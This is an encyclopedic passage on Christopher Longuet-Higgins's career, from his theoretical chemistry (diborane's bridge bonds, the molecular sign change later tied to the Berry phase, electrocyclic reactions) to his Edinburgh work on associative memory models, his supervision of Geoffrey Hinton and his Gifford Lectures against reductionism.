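# Christopher Longuet-Higgins: from theoretical chemistry to cognitive science

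## Oxford, London and Cambridge: the career in chemistry, 1941–1967

Christopher Longuet-Higgins (born in Kent, 11 April 1923; died in Brighton, 27 March 2004) was a British scientist who worked first in theoretical chemistry and then in cognitive science, the study of thought and perception. He held the chair of theoretical chemistry at Cambridge for thirteen years. In 1967, at 44, he gave it up to work on machine intelligence, as researchers at Edinburgh then called artificial intelligence, and from 1974 he worked at Sussex on vision and music. He left a subject in which he was a leading figure for one that had hardly any settled methods, and he did original work in both. The University of Edinburgh's obituary, *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, describes him as one of the last great polymaths and adds that the move surprised most chemists.

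The table lists his posts. Most of the dates come from his entry in the Royal Society's catalogue, *Longuet-Higgins; Hugh Christopher (1923–2004)*. The University of Edinburgh obituary is the source for the 1967 fellowship. His stay in Chicago must have fallen between Balliol and Manchester.

| Years | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1948 | Research Fellow | Balliol College, Oxford |
| about 1948–1949 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of Chicago |
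| 1949–1952 | Lecturer, then Reader, in Theoretical Chemistry | University of Manchester |
| 1952–1954 | Professor of Theoretical Physics | King's College London |
| 1954–1967 | John Humphrey Plummer Professor of Theoretical Chemistry | University of Cambridge |
| 1967–1968 | Senior research fellow of the Science Research Council, the public funder of university science | University of Edinburgh |
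| 1968–1974 | Royal Society Research Professor | University of Edinburgh |
| 1974–1988 | Royal Society Research Professor | University of Sussex |
| 1984–1986 | Director, Institute of Cognitive and Information Sciences | University of Sussex |

### Theoretical chemistry and the molecular orbital

Theoretical chemistry uses quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics to explain the structure and behaviour of molecules. The equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926 covers nearly all of it in principle, but nobody could solve it for an interesting molecule until fast computers arrived. Clary (2023) explains in *Theoretical chemistry in the 20th century* that chemists spent the intervening decades working with simple pictures of orbitals, the solutions of the equation for a single electron. Longuet-Higgins did most of his chemistry in that period and in that style.

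A molecular orbital is a quantum state of an electron that spreads over a whole molecule. Chemists build it by adding the orbitals of the separate atoms, each with a weight. In the hydrogen molecule, one atom contributes an orbital *a* and the other an orbital *b*. The sum *a* + *b* concentrates electron density between the two nuclei and has a low energy, so it is a bonding orbital. The difference *a* − *b* is zero halfway between them and has a high energy, so it is antibonding. An orbital holds at most two electrons. The hydrogen molecule has two, and both go into *a* + *b*, which holds the molecule together.

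The same method works for bigger molecules. Butadiene is a chain of four carbon atoms, each with one electron in an orbital that sticks out above and below the plane of the molecule. In the roughest useful approximation, an electron on any one of these carbons has energy α, neighbouring carbons interact with strength β (a negative number), and all other interactions are zero. The four atomic orbitals then give four molecular orbitals, with energies α + 1.62β, α + 0.62β, α − 0.62β and α − 1.62β. The four electrons fill the lowest two, for a total energy of 4α + 4.47β, compared with 4α + 4β for two isolated double bonds. The difference, 0.47β, is the extra stability the molecule gains because its electrons spread over the whole chain.

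The older rival, valence bond theory, starts from electron pairs that two atoms share. Linus Pauling at Caltech had used it to explain the structures of many molecules. Longuet-Higgins made his name by disputing Pauling's view of one small molecule.

### Winchester, Balliol and diborane

He went to school at Winchester College, where his circle consisted of his brother Michael, the future physicist Freeman Dyson and the future applied mathematician James Lighthill, whose report on artificial intelligence he answered in 1973. As a schoolboy he solved a problem about four-dimensional solids, unaware that someone else had solved it a few months before. In 1941 he went to Balliol College, Oxford, on a scholarship. He read chemistry, also took the first part of a music degree, and was the college's organ scholar. AIM25's *Longuet-Higgins, Christopher (1923-2004)*, an archive catalogue, records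 a first-class degree in 1945.

By then he had already published the work on diborane, B₂H₆, a poisonous gas that catches fire in air. The German chemist Alfred Stock isolated it in the years after 1912. Its formula resembles that of ethane, C₂H₆. Ethane has seven bonds (six between carbon and hydrogen, one between the carbons), which need two electrons each, or 14 in all. Each carbon contributes four outer electrons and each hydrogen one, which makes exactly 14. Boron contributes only three, so diborane has 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 electrons, two too few for ethane's structure.

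In *Under the Carbon Spell*, a history of the problem, Figueiredo (2011) describes chemists' attempts to make up the shortfall of electrons with ions, with electrons borrowed from boron's inner shells, and with one-electron bonds, which Pauling favoured. In 1937 Simon Bauer, also at Caltech, measured how diborane scatters electrons and concluded that the molecule had the ethane shape, with all six hydrogens at the same distance from boron. But the chemists who made the gas and reacted it had evidence that two of the six hydrogens behaved differently from the other four, which contradicted Bauer's structure. Figueiredo blames the long deadlock on a shared assumption that boron chemistry must resemble carbon chemistry.

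Longuet-Higgins wrote his solution as an essay in the summer of 1942 and didn't tell his tutor, R. P. Bell, until he came back to Oxford. Whitley and Belding (2020) tell the story in *Diborane*, using documents from the Balliol library. Longuet-Higgins and Bell (1943) published the solution in *The structure of the boron hydrides*. In their structure, each boron has two ordinary hydrogens of its own and the other two hydrogens bridge the borons, one on either side, with no separate boron–boron bond.

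The bridged structure accounts for all 12 valence electrons. The four ordinary B–H bonds use 8. Each boron has one of its three electrons left after forming two of these bonds, and each bridging hydrogen contributes one, which gives the other 4, two for each bridge. In molecular orbital theory, three atomic orbitals, one from each boron and one from the bridging hydrogen, combine into three molecular orbitals, and the two electrons fill the lowest. One pair of electrons therefore binds three atoms. Chemists call this a three-centre, two-electron bond, and it was an exception to the rule that a bond joins two atoms.

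The bridge shape was not new in 1943. Figueiredo traces it to Walter Dilthey, who drew it in 1921 without saying where the electrons went, and to Angus Core at Manchester, who in 1927 placed the electrons but gave no three-dimensional arrangement. B. V. Nekrassov revived the idea in 1940, followed by Y. K. Syrkin and M. E. Diatkina in 1941. Longuet-Higgins and Bell themselves began their history of the question with Dilthey. Figueiredo concludes that their Oxford paper made the bridge a serious candidate, which seems fair.

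Sources differ on who deserves credit for the theory of the bond. Figueiredo credits William Lipscomb of Harvard and dates it to 1956. But in his Nobel lecture, *The Boranes and Their Relatives*, Lipscomb (1976) says that Longuet-Higgins had "clearly formulated" the three-centre bridge bond. Lipscomb himself, with W. H. Eberhardt and Bryce Crawford, extended three-centre bonds in 1954 to groups of three borons and so to the larger boron hydrides. He adds that Longuet-Higgins independently reached an orbital description almost like theirs. He also notes, as the electron count above suggests, that these "electron deficient" molecules are not short of electrons, since they have enough to fill every bonding orbital.

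The experimental evidence came mainly from infrared light, which a molecule absorbs at the frequencies at which it can bend and stretch. Whitley and Belding single out an absorption at 412 cm⁻¹, which occurs when the molecule folds about its two bridging hydrogens, like a book about its spine. An ethane-like molecule has no such motion. F. Stitt had published infrared and thermodynamic evidence for the bridge in 1940 and 1941. Bell and Longuet-Higgins then worked out how any bridged molecule of the type X₂Y₆ should vibrate, in a paper that the physicist Douglas Hartree refereed for the Royal Society. Pauling still spent three pages of the 1945 edition of his textbook defending the ethane shape. W. C. Price's infrared study of 1948 ruled out that shape, and in 1951 Kenneth Hedberg and Verner Schomaker confirmed the bridges by electron diffraction, the method that had misled Bauer. The distance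 from boron to a bridging hydrogen is 1.33 ångströms, compared with 1.19 for an ordinary one.

### Coulson, King's and the Cambridge chair

Longuet-Higgins did his doctorate under Charles Coulson, who had been the first research student of John Lennard-Jones, Cambridge's first professor of theoretical chemistry. His 1947 thesis was titled *Some problems in theoretical chemistry by the method of molecular orbitals*. He and Coulson also wrote a series of papers on *The electronic structure of conjugated systems*, molecules such as butadiene and benzene in which single and double bonds alternate. The Royal Society's list of archive documents connected with him, *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, shows that Lennard-Jones refereed the papers.

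The series used the α and β of the butadiene example more generally. Coulson and Longuet-Higgins showed that when α changes slightly on one atom, for example because a nitrogen replaces a carbon, the rate at which the total energy changes with that α equals the electron charge on the atom. Half the rate at which the energy changes with a bond's β equals the bond order, a measure of the bond's double-bond character. Chemists could use such formulas to estimate how a substitution would affect a hydrocarbon already worked out, without solving the whole problem again.

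After Chicago and Manchester, he succeeded Coulson as professor of theoretical physics at King's College London in 1952. He inherited a research student there, Peter Higgs, who later predicted the particle that bears his name. Clary lists Higgs among Coulson's students, and other biographical accounts list him among Longuet-Higgins's. Both are correct, because Higgs began under Coulson and finished under Longuet-Higgins, with a 1954 thesis on molecular vibrations.

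That year, aged 31, Longuet-Higgins took the Cambridge chair that Lennard-Jones had held. He became a fellow of Corpus Christi College and the first warden of Leckhampton House, its residence for graduate students. Two styles of theoretical chemistry were developing in Cambridge at the time. Frank Boys and John Pople were preparing the way for large computer calculations, while Longuet-Higgins's group, according to Clary, concentrated on simple qualitative uses of molecular orbitals that led to new predictions.

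Cyclobutadiene, a square of four carbons, shows what the second style could do. The method used for the chain gives the square one orbital at α + 2β, two at α and one at α − 2β. Two of the four electrons fill the lowest orbital. The other two go into the pair at α, where they add nothing to the binding, so the total energy, 4α + 4β, is the same as that of two isolated double bonds. The free molecule should therefore be very reactive. But a transition metal has orbitals of the right shape to combine with the half-empty pair. Longuet-Higgins and Leslie Orgel predicted in 1956 that cyclobutadiene would be stable when attached to such a metal, and by 1959 chemists had made such a compound.

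In 1958 he founded *Molecular Physics*, a journal meant to publish work by both chemists and physicists, and he edited it until 1961. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow on 20 March 1958, when he was 34.

### The sign change of 1958

His most far-reaching Cambridge result appeared that same year, in a paper on the Jahn–Teller effect written with U. Öpik, M. H. L. Pryce and R. A. Sack. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, so chemists first work out the energy of the electrons with the nuclei held still, and repeat this for every arrangement of the nuclei. This gives an energy surface, a kind of landscape over which the nuclei move. Each electronic state has its own surface. The surfaces usually stay apart, but two of them can touch. In 1937 Hermann Jahn and Edward Teller had shown that when symmetry forces two electronic states of a non-linear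 molecule to have equal energy, the molecule lowers its energy by distorting. The symmetrical shape is then a point where two surfaces meet.

Let *x* and *y* measure two independent distortions away from the meeting point. Close to it, the energies of the two electronic states come from a small matrix:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} x & y\\ y & -x\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=r\cos\varphi,\quad y=r\sin\varphi$$

Here *r* is the distance from the meeting point and φ the direction. The two energies are +*r* and −*r*. Plotted above the plane of *x* and *y* they form two cones that touch at their tips, hence the name conical intersection. The state with energy +*r* is the pair of weights

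$$\left(\cos\tfrac{\varphi}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\varphi}{2}\right)$$

which one can check by multiplying it by the matrix. The first entry comes out as *r*(cos φ cos φ/2 + sin φ sin φ/2), which is *r* cos φ/2, and the second as *r* sin φ/2.

The state depends on the half-angle, φ/2. If the molecule starts at φ = 0, where the state is (1, 0), and moves slowly round the meeting point, the state is (0, 1) after half a circuit. After a full circuit φ has grown by 360 degrees but φ/2 by only 180, so the state is (−1, 0). The nuclei are back where they began and the matrix is the same as before, but the electronic wave function has reversed its sign. The lower state does the same. The size and shape of the loop make no difference, provided that it goes once round the meeting point. A loop that does not enclose the point brings the state back unchanged.

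The reversal has consequences even though a wave function and its negative describe the same electronic state. The complete wave function of the molecule is the electronic part multiplied by a nuclear part, and this product must have a single value at each arrangement of the nuclei. If the electronic part changes sign round the loop, the nuclear part must change sign too.

In the Jahn–Teller case the sign reversal alters the energy levels. The energy needed to stretch a molecule grows as *r*², and adding this to the lower cone produces a circular trough around the meeting point. When the trough is deep enough, the molecule moves round it much as a particle moves on a ring. The nuclear wave function varies as *e*^(*ij*φ), with energy *Aj*², where *A* is a constant for the molecule. On an ordinary ring *j* must be a whole number, which gives levels at 0, *A*, 4*A* and 9*A*, but the sign reversal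 makes *j* half of an odd number (±1/2, ±3/2 and so on), which gives levels at *A*/4, 9*A*/4 and 25*A*/4. The lowest level is then a pair of states instead of a single one, and the first step up is 2*A* instead of *A*. Both changes affect the pattern of lines in the spectrum, and they occur even if the molecule never comes near the symmetrical shape at the centre.

Clary writes that the sign change "is now known as the Berry Phase", though strictly it is a special case of that phase. In 1984 the physicist Michael Berry showed that any quantum system carried slowly round a closed path picks up a phase that depends on the geometry of the path, which is why it is also called the geometric phase. For two states that meet at a point, Berry's phase is half the solid angle that the path spans as seen from that point. A loop in the plane of *x* and *y* spans half a sphere, or 2π, so the phase is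 π, which means multiplication by −1. S. Pancharatnam had found a related phase for polarised light in 1956. Longuet-Higgins and his co-authors described the molecular case 26 years before Berry's general theory.

### Non-rigid molecules and closing rings

Chemists classify the energy levels of a molecule by its symmetry, which they had defined by the rotations and reflections that leave a rigid framework looking the same. But some molecules have no rigid framework. Ammonia, NH₃, is a shallow pyramid that turns inside out billions of times a second. In *The symmetry groups of non-rigid molecules* (1963), Longuet-Higgins replaced the rotations and reflections with swaps of identical nuclei and the inversion of all the particles' positions through the centre of mass, which make sense for a molecule of any shape. He kept only the operations he called feasible, meaning those the molecule can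 carry out without crossing an insuperable energy barrier.

Ammonia's three hydrogens allow 6 permutations, each with or without the reversal, which makes 12 operations. All 12 are feasible if the experiment can detect the umbrella motion. Otherwise only 6 are, and these form the same group as the symmetries of a rigid pyramid. The symmetry group a spectroscopist needs therefore depends partly on how finely the experiment measures.

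Longuet-Higgins also used symmetry in a short 1965 paper with E. W. Abrahamson, *The Electronic Mechanism of Electrocyclic Reactions*. In an electrocyclic reaction, a chain closes into a ring or a ring opens. When butadiene closes to cyclobutene, the two end carbons must twist so that their orbitals can overlap. They can twist in the same direction or in opposite directions, and if they carry marker groups, the two routes give different products. Robert Woodward and Roald Hoffmann had just published rules for which route occurs. Longuet-Higgins and Abrahamson derived the route with a correlation diagram, which joins each orbital of the starting molecule to a product orbital of the same symmetry.

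Twisting in the same sense preserves a rotation axis throughout the reaction, and twisting in opposite senses preserves a mirror plane. Each orbital is either symmetric (S) or antisymmetric (A) under the operation in question:

| Orbital | Same sense (axis) | Opposite senses (mirror) |
|---|---|---|
| Butadiene, first filled | A | S |
| Butadiene, second filled | S | A |
| Butadiene, lowest empty | A | S |
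| Cyclobutene, filled σ (the new ring bond) | S | S |
| Cyclobutene, filled π (the double bond) | A | S |
| Cyclobutene, lowest empty | S | A |

With respect to the axis, butadiene and cyclobutene each have one symmetric and one antisymmetric filled orbital. Butadiene's filled orbitals can therefore turn into cyclobutene's filled orbitals, and heat is enough to drive the reaction. With respect to the mirror, butadiene's second filled orbital is antisymmetric, and the only low-energy orbital in cyclobutene that matches it is empty. This route would leave the product in a highly excited state, so heat does not favour it. Light can make the route possible by lifting one electron into butadiene's lowest empty orbital, which connects to a filled orbital of cyclobutene. Heat and light should therefore twist the ends of the molecule in different ways, and experiments confirm this. Longuet-Higgins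 returned to these reactions in the 1970s, in an argument about whether chemistry reduces to physics.

According to the University of Edinburgh obituary, many people thought him unlucky not to receive a Nobel Prize for his chemistry. Obituaries tend to be generous, but this opinion has some basis. Longuet-Higgins had done early work on the boron hydrides, for which Lipscomb won the 1976 prize, and on orbital theories of chemical reactions, for which Hoffmann and Kenichi Fukui won the 1981 prize. He had left chemistry well before either award. By the age of 40 he had done all the chemistry he wanted to do, according to ILLC's *H.C. Longuet-Higgins (1923-2004)* (2004), a notice from the logic institute of the University of Amsterdam. David Buckingham, a former student of Pople, took over the Cambridge chair in 1969.

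## The move to Edinburgh and the models of memory, 1967–1974

During the 1960s Longuet-Higgins became interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. Bushell, the Royal Society's archivist of modern records, writes that Longuet-Higgins saw computers and artificial intelligence as useful tools for studying these processes logically. According to AIM25, he had always been interested in what scientific analysis could contribute to philosophical questions. Richard Gregory, a Cambridge psychologist who worked on perception, had similar ambitions. They planned to set up a brain research institute and looked for a university that would support it.

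Donald Michie persuaded them to come to Edinburgh instead. Michie had been a code-breaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, and had led a small research group at Edinburgh since 1963. The university made the group the Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965 and created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966. These dates come from a history written for the university by Jim Howe, who later headed its Department of Artificial Intelligence. Howe says that Michie had won over both men by October 1966.

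Accounts of the move differ because they merge separate events. Longuet-Higgins and Gregory arrived in 1967, but ILLC gives that as the year the department was founded. Longuet-Higgins spent his first year at Edinburgh on the Science Research Council fellowship, but some summaries omit this and take him straight from the Cambridge chair to the Royal Society post.

### The department and its quarrels

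The founders led separate groups. Gregory ran the Bionics Research Laboratory from 1967 to 1970. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Longuet-Higgins headed the Theoretical Section from 1967 to 1971 and then, until 1973, the Theoretical Psychology Unit, which was part of a new School of Artificial Intelligence. Former members tend to use the later name for the whole period.

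With the linguist Jimmy Thorne, he also founded the School of Epistemics, named after the Greek word for knowledge. The school was for people from any department who were interested in the mind, so it came closer to the original Cambridge plan than Michie's department did.

The founders disagreed from the start about what research in artificial intelligence was for, according to the University of Edinburgh's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*. Michie, according to Howe, was mainly interested in design principles, while Longuet-Higgins wanted to understand people. Such a difference need not split a department, but this one also had practical problems. Gregory, as chairman, did most of the routine work. When he left in 1970 for Bristol, where the Medical Research Council funded a Brain and Perception Laboratory, nobody was keen to take over his duties.

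Bushell describes growing friction over this burden and over access to computers. Computing was scarce. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, Geoffrey Hinton remembers that about 40 researchers shared a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory when he came as a graduate student in 1972. The friction became serious enough for the university to consider moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

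### Memory as a hologram

Longuet-Higgins's first contribution to the new subject was a theory of how memory might survive damage. An ordinary computer keeps each item in its own place, and if that place fails, the item is lost. Brains seemed to work differently. The American psychologist Karl Lashley had trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cortex. The more tissue he removed, the worse they performed, and it made little difference where he removed it from. Willshaw's thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), which Longuet-Higgins supervised, cites Lashley's result as a main reason for studying stores in which each location helps to hold many items.

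A hologram, which the physicist Dennis Gabor invented in 1948, is a store of this type. In the usual experiment, a half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam in two. One half strikes an object and scatters onto a photographic plate, while the other goes directly to the plate, which records the pattern the two make where they overlap. When the direct beam alone shines through the developed plate, it recreates the light from the object, and a viewer sees the object again. Every point on the plate has received light from every point on the object, so the whole image is visible through any part of the plate. P. J. van Heerden of the Polaroid company had suggested in 1963 that memory might work in a similar way.

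In 1968 Longuet-Higgins extended the idea from pictures to signals that unfold in time, such as a tune, with a device he called the holophone. It has a large bank of resonators, each of which responds to a narrow band of frequencies and feeds its own amplifier. The device's output is the sum of the amplifiers' outputs. To record a signal, the device turns up each amplifier in proportion to the energy that the signal has put into its resonator. No amplifier corresponds to a particular moment of the tune, and recording a second tune adds to the settings of the same amplifiers.

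Playing the beginning of a recorded signal then brings out the rest. Let *f*₁ stand for the frequency content of the beginning and *f*₂ for that of the remainder (each includes the phase as well as the strength of every frequency). The recording has raised the amplifiers in proportion to |*f*₁ + *f*₂|². When the beginning alone goes in, the amplifiers multiply it by this amount:

$$f_1\,|f_1+f_2|^2=|f_1|^2 f_2+\text{other terms}$$

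The first term on the right is the missing remainder multiplied by |*f*₁|². This factor blurs the remainder with the autocorrelation of the beginning, which measures how well the beginning matches a delayed copy of itself. An irregular signal matches itself well only at zero delay, so the blurring is slight and the remainder comes out at the right time. The other terms are mostly noise.

The noise was a serious weakness. For random signals, the signal-to-noise ratio in recall equals the length of the cue divided by the length of everything recorded, so a cue that makes up a tenth of the recording brings back the rest with ten times as much noise as signal. The cue must also arrive at exactly the recorded tempo, whereas people recognise a tune at many speeds. And the resonators' frequencies must not drift, which would be difficult for nerve cells to achieve.

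Gabor replied within weeks in *Holographic Model of Temporal Recall* (Gabor, 1968). He called the device "most interesting" and proposed another model that he thought closer to true holography. He also observed that any physical system able to correlate pairs of patterns could do what a hologram does. This meant the resonators were unnecessary, and Longuet-Higgins's group started from this observation in their next work.

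### The associative net

Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins first imagined an optical device, the correlograph, made of black cards with pinholes. It stored many pairs of patterns on one card and could recognise a pattern that had moved sideways. But provocative comments from Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, drew their attention to the difficulty of building such a device out of nerve tissue. They gave up recognising displaced patterns and arrived at a simpler design, the associative net. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) presented both devices in under three pages of *Nature*.

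The net is a grid. Input lines run across it and output lines run up it, with a switch at every crossing. All the switches start off. To store a pair of patterns, one activates the input lines of the first pattern and the output lines of the second, and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. A switch that is already on stays on. To recall a pattern, one activates only the input lines of the cue. An output line fires if the number of active input lines connected to it by switches that are on reaches a threshold, set at the number of active lines in the cue.

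A net with four inputs and four outputs is small enough to check by hand. Pair A links inputs {1,2} with outputs {1,3}, and pair B links inputs {2,4} with outputs {2,3}. With both pairs stored, the cue {1,2} sends two pulses to output 1, one to output 2, two to output 3 and none to output 4. With the threshold at 2, outputs 1 and 3 fire, which is correct. The cue {2,4} likewise returns {2,3}.

Now add pair C, which links inputs {1,4} with outputs {1,2}. The table shows which pairs call for each switch.

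| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | A, C | C | A | off |
| Input 2 | A | B | A, B | off |
| Input 3 | off | off | off | off |
| Input 4 | C | B, C | B | off |

The cue {1,2} still reaches outputs 1 and 3 twice, but it also reaches output 2 twice, once through a switch that belongs to pair C and once through one that belongs to pair B. Output 2 therefore fires, although it was never part of pair A. All three cues now return {1,2,3}, so the net can no longer distinguish the three pairs, even though every switch worked according to the rule.

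The example in *Nature* was a little bigger, with eight lines in each direction and four pairs of three-line patterns. Storing those pairs turned on exactly half of the 64 switches. Three of the cues returned the right answer, and the fourth returned it with one extra line.

How much can such a net hold before errors take over? Suppose that it has *N* input lines and *N* output lines, and that *R* pairs of random patterns, each with *M* active lines, have gone into it. If *p* is the fraction of switches now on, then

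$$1-p=e^{-RM^2/N^2}$$

An output line that ought to stay silent will fire only if all *M* of its switches on the active inputs happen to be on, which has probability *p*ᴹ. About *Np*ᴹ lines will therefore fire by mistake. Willshaw and his co-authors took one such line per recall as the limit, so that *Np*ᴹ = 1. It takes roughly *M* log₂*N* bits to specify one output pattern, so the net as a whole stores *RM* log₂*N* bits. Dividing by the *N*² switches and substituting from the two conditions gives

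$$\text{bits per switch}=\log_2 p\;\ln(1-p)$$

The expression is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Since a switch with two positions can hold at most one bit, the net stores information 69 per cent as densely as an ordinary computer memory, which cannot recall by association. When *p* is one half, *M* must be log₂*N* and the limit on the number of pairs is *N*² ln 2/*M*². For the four-line net above, this comes to 2.8 pairs. The formula is meant for large nets, but it correctly predicts where this small one breaks down.

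Real nets only approach the limit of 0.69 bits per switch. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated in 1970 that a net with a million lines each way, which they thought a plausible size for a piece of cortex, would reach 0.54. It could hold about 1.7 billion pairs, provided that each pattern used only 20 of the million lines. They also calculated that if half of the switches that should be on failed at random, the net could still recall accurately, but each pattern would need 84 active lines and the capacity would drop to 0.044 bits per switch, about a twelfth of that of the undamaged net. The same numbers apply to an intact net that receives only half of each cue.

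Parts of the nervous system could play these roles. The input lines would be the fibres of one set of nerve cells and the output lines the receiving branches of another. The switches would be synapses (junctions between cells) that become effective once the cells on both sides have fired together. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed such a synapse in 1949. David Marr, then at Cambridge, published a theory of the cerebellum in 1969 that treated its large Purkinje cells in much the same way as the net's output lines. Marr had reached the idea independently and slightly earlier, which made the principle look more promising. But the evidence was a resemblance between the diagram and the anatomy, and the *Nature* paper acknowledged that quite possibly no system in the brain corresponds exactly to the net.

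Van Heerden defended the hologram in *Nature* in January 1970, in an exchange that Willshaw reprints with his thesis. He objected that the net could not recognise an image that had moved, changed size or become slightly distorted. Its inventors replied that a purely linear device such as the hologram could not clean up its output the way their thresholds did, but they conceded that neither model explained the flexibility of human perception. The net also has a logical limit. If two cues fire the same output line, any other cue made up of lines from those two must fire it too. In the small example, {1,2} and {2,4} both fire output 3, so the net could not store {1,4} with a pattern that leaves out output 3.

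### Geoffrey Hinton and the turn to programs

While working on memory, Longuet-Higgins also wrote programs that dealt with language and, increasingly, music. Bushell mentions a computer-assisted typewriter from Longuet-Higgins's early years at Edinburgh, which demonstrated a rudimentary form of predictive text. His group also tried simple question-and-answer conversations with a computer, and his papers include one between him and a machine called Fred.

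According to Galanos and Hinton, Longuet-Higgins had given up on neural networks, which store knowledge in the strengths of many connections, by the time Hinton arrived. He now favoured symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols. Hinton attributes the change partly to Terry Winograd's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which described a program that carried out typed English commands about coloured blocks in a simulated world. Hinton adds that Longuet-Higgins liked things clean and neat and disliked probabilities.

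This explanation rests on Hinton's memory half a century later. It is plausible, but the change was probably less sudden than he makes it sound, since Bushell counts programs for English and music among Longuet-Higgins's initial interests at Edinburgh. The remark about probabilities also needs qualifying, because the calculation of the net's capacity is probabilistic throughout, although the switches and thresholds are all-or-none, as Hinton says his supervisor preferred.

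Hinton had come to build a network that would learn language with no innate grammar. Almost everyone except Willshaw told him he was wasting his time, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not compute some elementary functions. Hinton and Longuet-Higgins argued for years, often shouting. Hinton says that Longuet-Higgins would listen and understand, then tell him it was the wrong approach. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic programs if he had no success in six months, then ask for another six when the time was up. No second witness confirms these scenes, but they fit the University of Edinburgh obituary, which describes a tough supervisor whose comments made many invited speakers wilt.

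Hinton's first talk to the group, in 1973, addressed a standard complaint that neural networks could not interrupt one task to carry out another of the same kind and then resume the first. His network drew capital letters, and it made an I by drawing a T and then adding a stroke along the bottom. It therefore had to reuse the same artificial neurons for the T without losing its place in the I. A short-term associative memory stored the interrupted state and restored it afterwards. Longuet-Higgins had been publishing on associative memory only three years before, yet Hinton doesn't think anybody in the audience understood the talk.

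Steve Isard, a researcher in the group, in effect took over as Hinton's adviser and steered him towards an easier problem, recognizing handwritten characters. Hinton suspects that he survived as a student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and getting rid of him would have been embarrassing. He moved to Sussex with the group in 1974. About a year later, when Longuet-Higgins was stuck on a music program, Hinton suggested a way to write it. As Hinton tells it, Longuet-Higgins was amazed and asked how he could do this when he couldn't do anything else.

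Hinton went on to San Diego and then to Carnegie Mellon University. Between 1983 and 1985 he used statistical physics to create the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to recognise characteristic features in a set of data. He also helped introduce backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. In 2012 he and two students at Toronto built an image-recognition network whose success persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. He received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024).

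The other half went to John Hopfield, whose best-known network, published in 1982, is an associative memory. A few months before the prize, Hinton had told Galanos that if Hopfield's network had come first, people could easily have seen Willshaw's as an advance on it, and that Willshaw had never received the credit he deserved.

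## Mind, programs and the Lighthill report, 1971–1974

By the time Hinton arrived, Longuet-Higgins had already explained in public why he thought programs were the right way to study the mind. In 1971–72 he shared the University of Edinburgh's Gifford Lectures with the Oxford philosophers Anthony Kenny and John Lucas and the Edinburgh biologist C. H. Waddington. The Gifford Lectures are an endowed series on natural theology, a subject the Scottish universities interpret broadly. The four speakers took turns lecturing on the nature of mind and argued with each other in front of the audience.

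### The argument against reductionism

In the second lecture, *The Failure of Reductionism*, Longuet-Higgins attacked the idea that each science is really a branch of the one below it, so that chemistry is really physics, biology is chemistry, and psychology is the physiology of nerves. He accepted that nothing a chemist or a psychologist asserts about matter may conflict with the laws of physics. Clairvoyance fails this test, he said, because in physics a later event cannot influence an earlier one. But he denied that a higher science must get its concepts from a lower one.

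Longuet-Higgins took his first example from his own work on electrocyclic reactions, the ring closures he had worked on in 1965. In the example, a chemist asks a physicist, who believes that quantum mechanics explains all of chemistry in principle, to explain these reactions. The physicist will first ask, "What are electrocyclic reactions?" To answer the chemist, he must learn how chemists classify molecules and their reactions, and by then he has become a chemist himself.

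The other example came from physics itself. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they allow heat to flow from a cold body to a hot one. Nineteenth-century physicists needed the concepts of temperature and entropy (a measure of disorder) to describe the flow of heat from hot to cold, and these concepts only make sense when the motions of the individual particles are largely unknown. Longuet-Higgins asked why anyone should expect physics to supply the concepts of every other science when one part of physics cannot supply the concepts that another part needs.

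Entropy is the better example. A reductionist can answer the first example by saying that the physicist merely lacks a definition, which a chemist could give him in terms of nuclei and electrons. Longuet-Higgins expected some listeners to find the point pedantic. The flow of heat is harder to explain away, because nobody can derive it from mechanics without adding an assumption about probabilities or about how the system started. Lucas agreed with the conclusion but said that his "logical conscience" would not let him accept the arguments. Waddington thought that physicists might one day enlarge their basic concepts to take in new phenomena. Longuet-Higgins answered that the Schrödinger equation determines what happens in chemistry and had survived so much testing that there was no point in changing it. He therefore did not doubt that physics determines how molecules behave, and his claim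 was about which questions and concepts a science needs.

He then applied the argument to the mind, using a computer as his example. A physicist who had never seen a computer would find a large number of magnetic memory elements inside it and lose interest. A neurophysiologist would trace the wires and record the pulses. Neither would understand what was happening until someone told them about programs and programming languages. He thought students of the brain had the same difficulty. To explain how the brain works, they first needed a description of mental activity, and it could not be in terms of nerve cells if nerve cells were to explain it. He proposed that psychologists describe thought using algorithms, which are precisely ordered sets of instructions, and take account of the concepts of logic and linguistics.

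Longuet-Higgins still considered the brain relevant. In the discussion, he distinguished three questions about a computation: what its logic is, how the computer interprets the programming language, and how the circuits work. He said that anyone whose theory of the computation does not fit the circuits is "talking rubbish". Physiologists can therefore refute a theory of thought, although they cannot supply one from their own concepts. David Marr's work on vision later made a similar division into three levels famous.

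Longuet-Higgins also wanted psychologists to listen to people's reports of their own thinking. He mentioned A. C. Aitken, an Edinburgh mathematician who could describe in some detail how he worked out the cube root of a nine-figure number in his head. Kenny objected that the images in Einstein's head are irrelevant, and that what matters is the expression of his thoughts in symbols, which other people can understand and criticise. Longuet-Higgins replied that teachers try to pass on their ways of thinking by describing them, and asked "what the hell is a university for?" if this had no value.

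### Clocks, leaves and noughts and crosses

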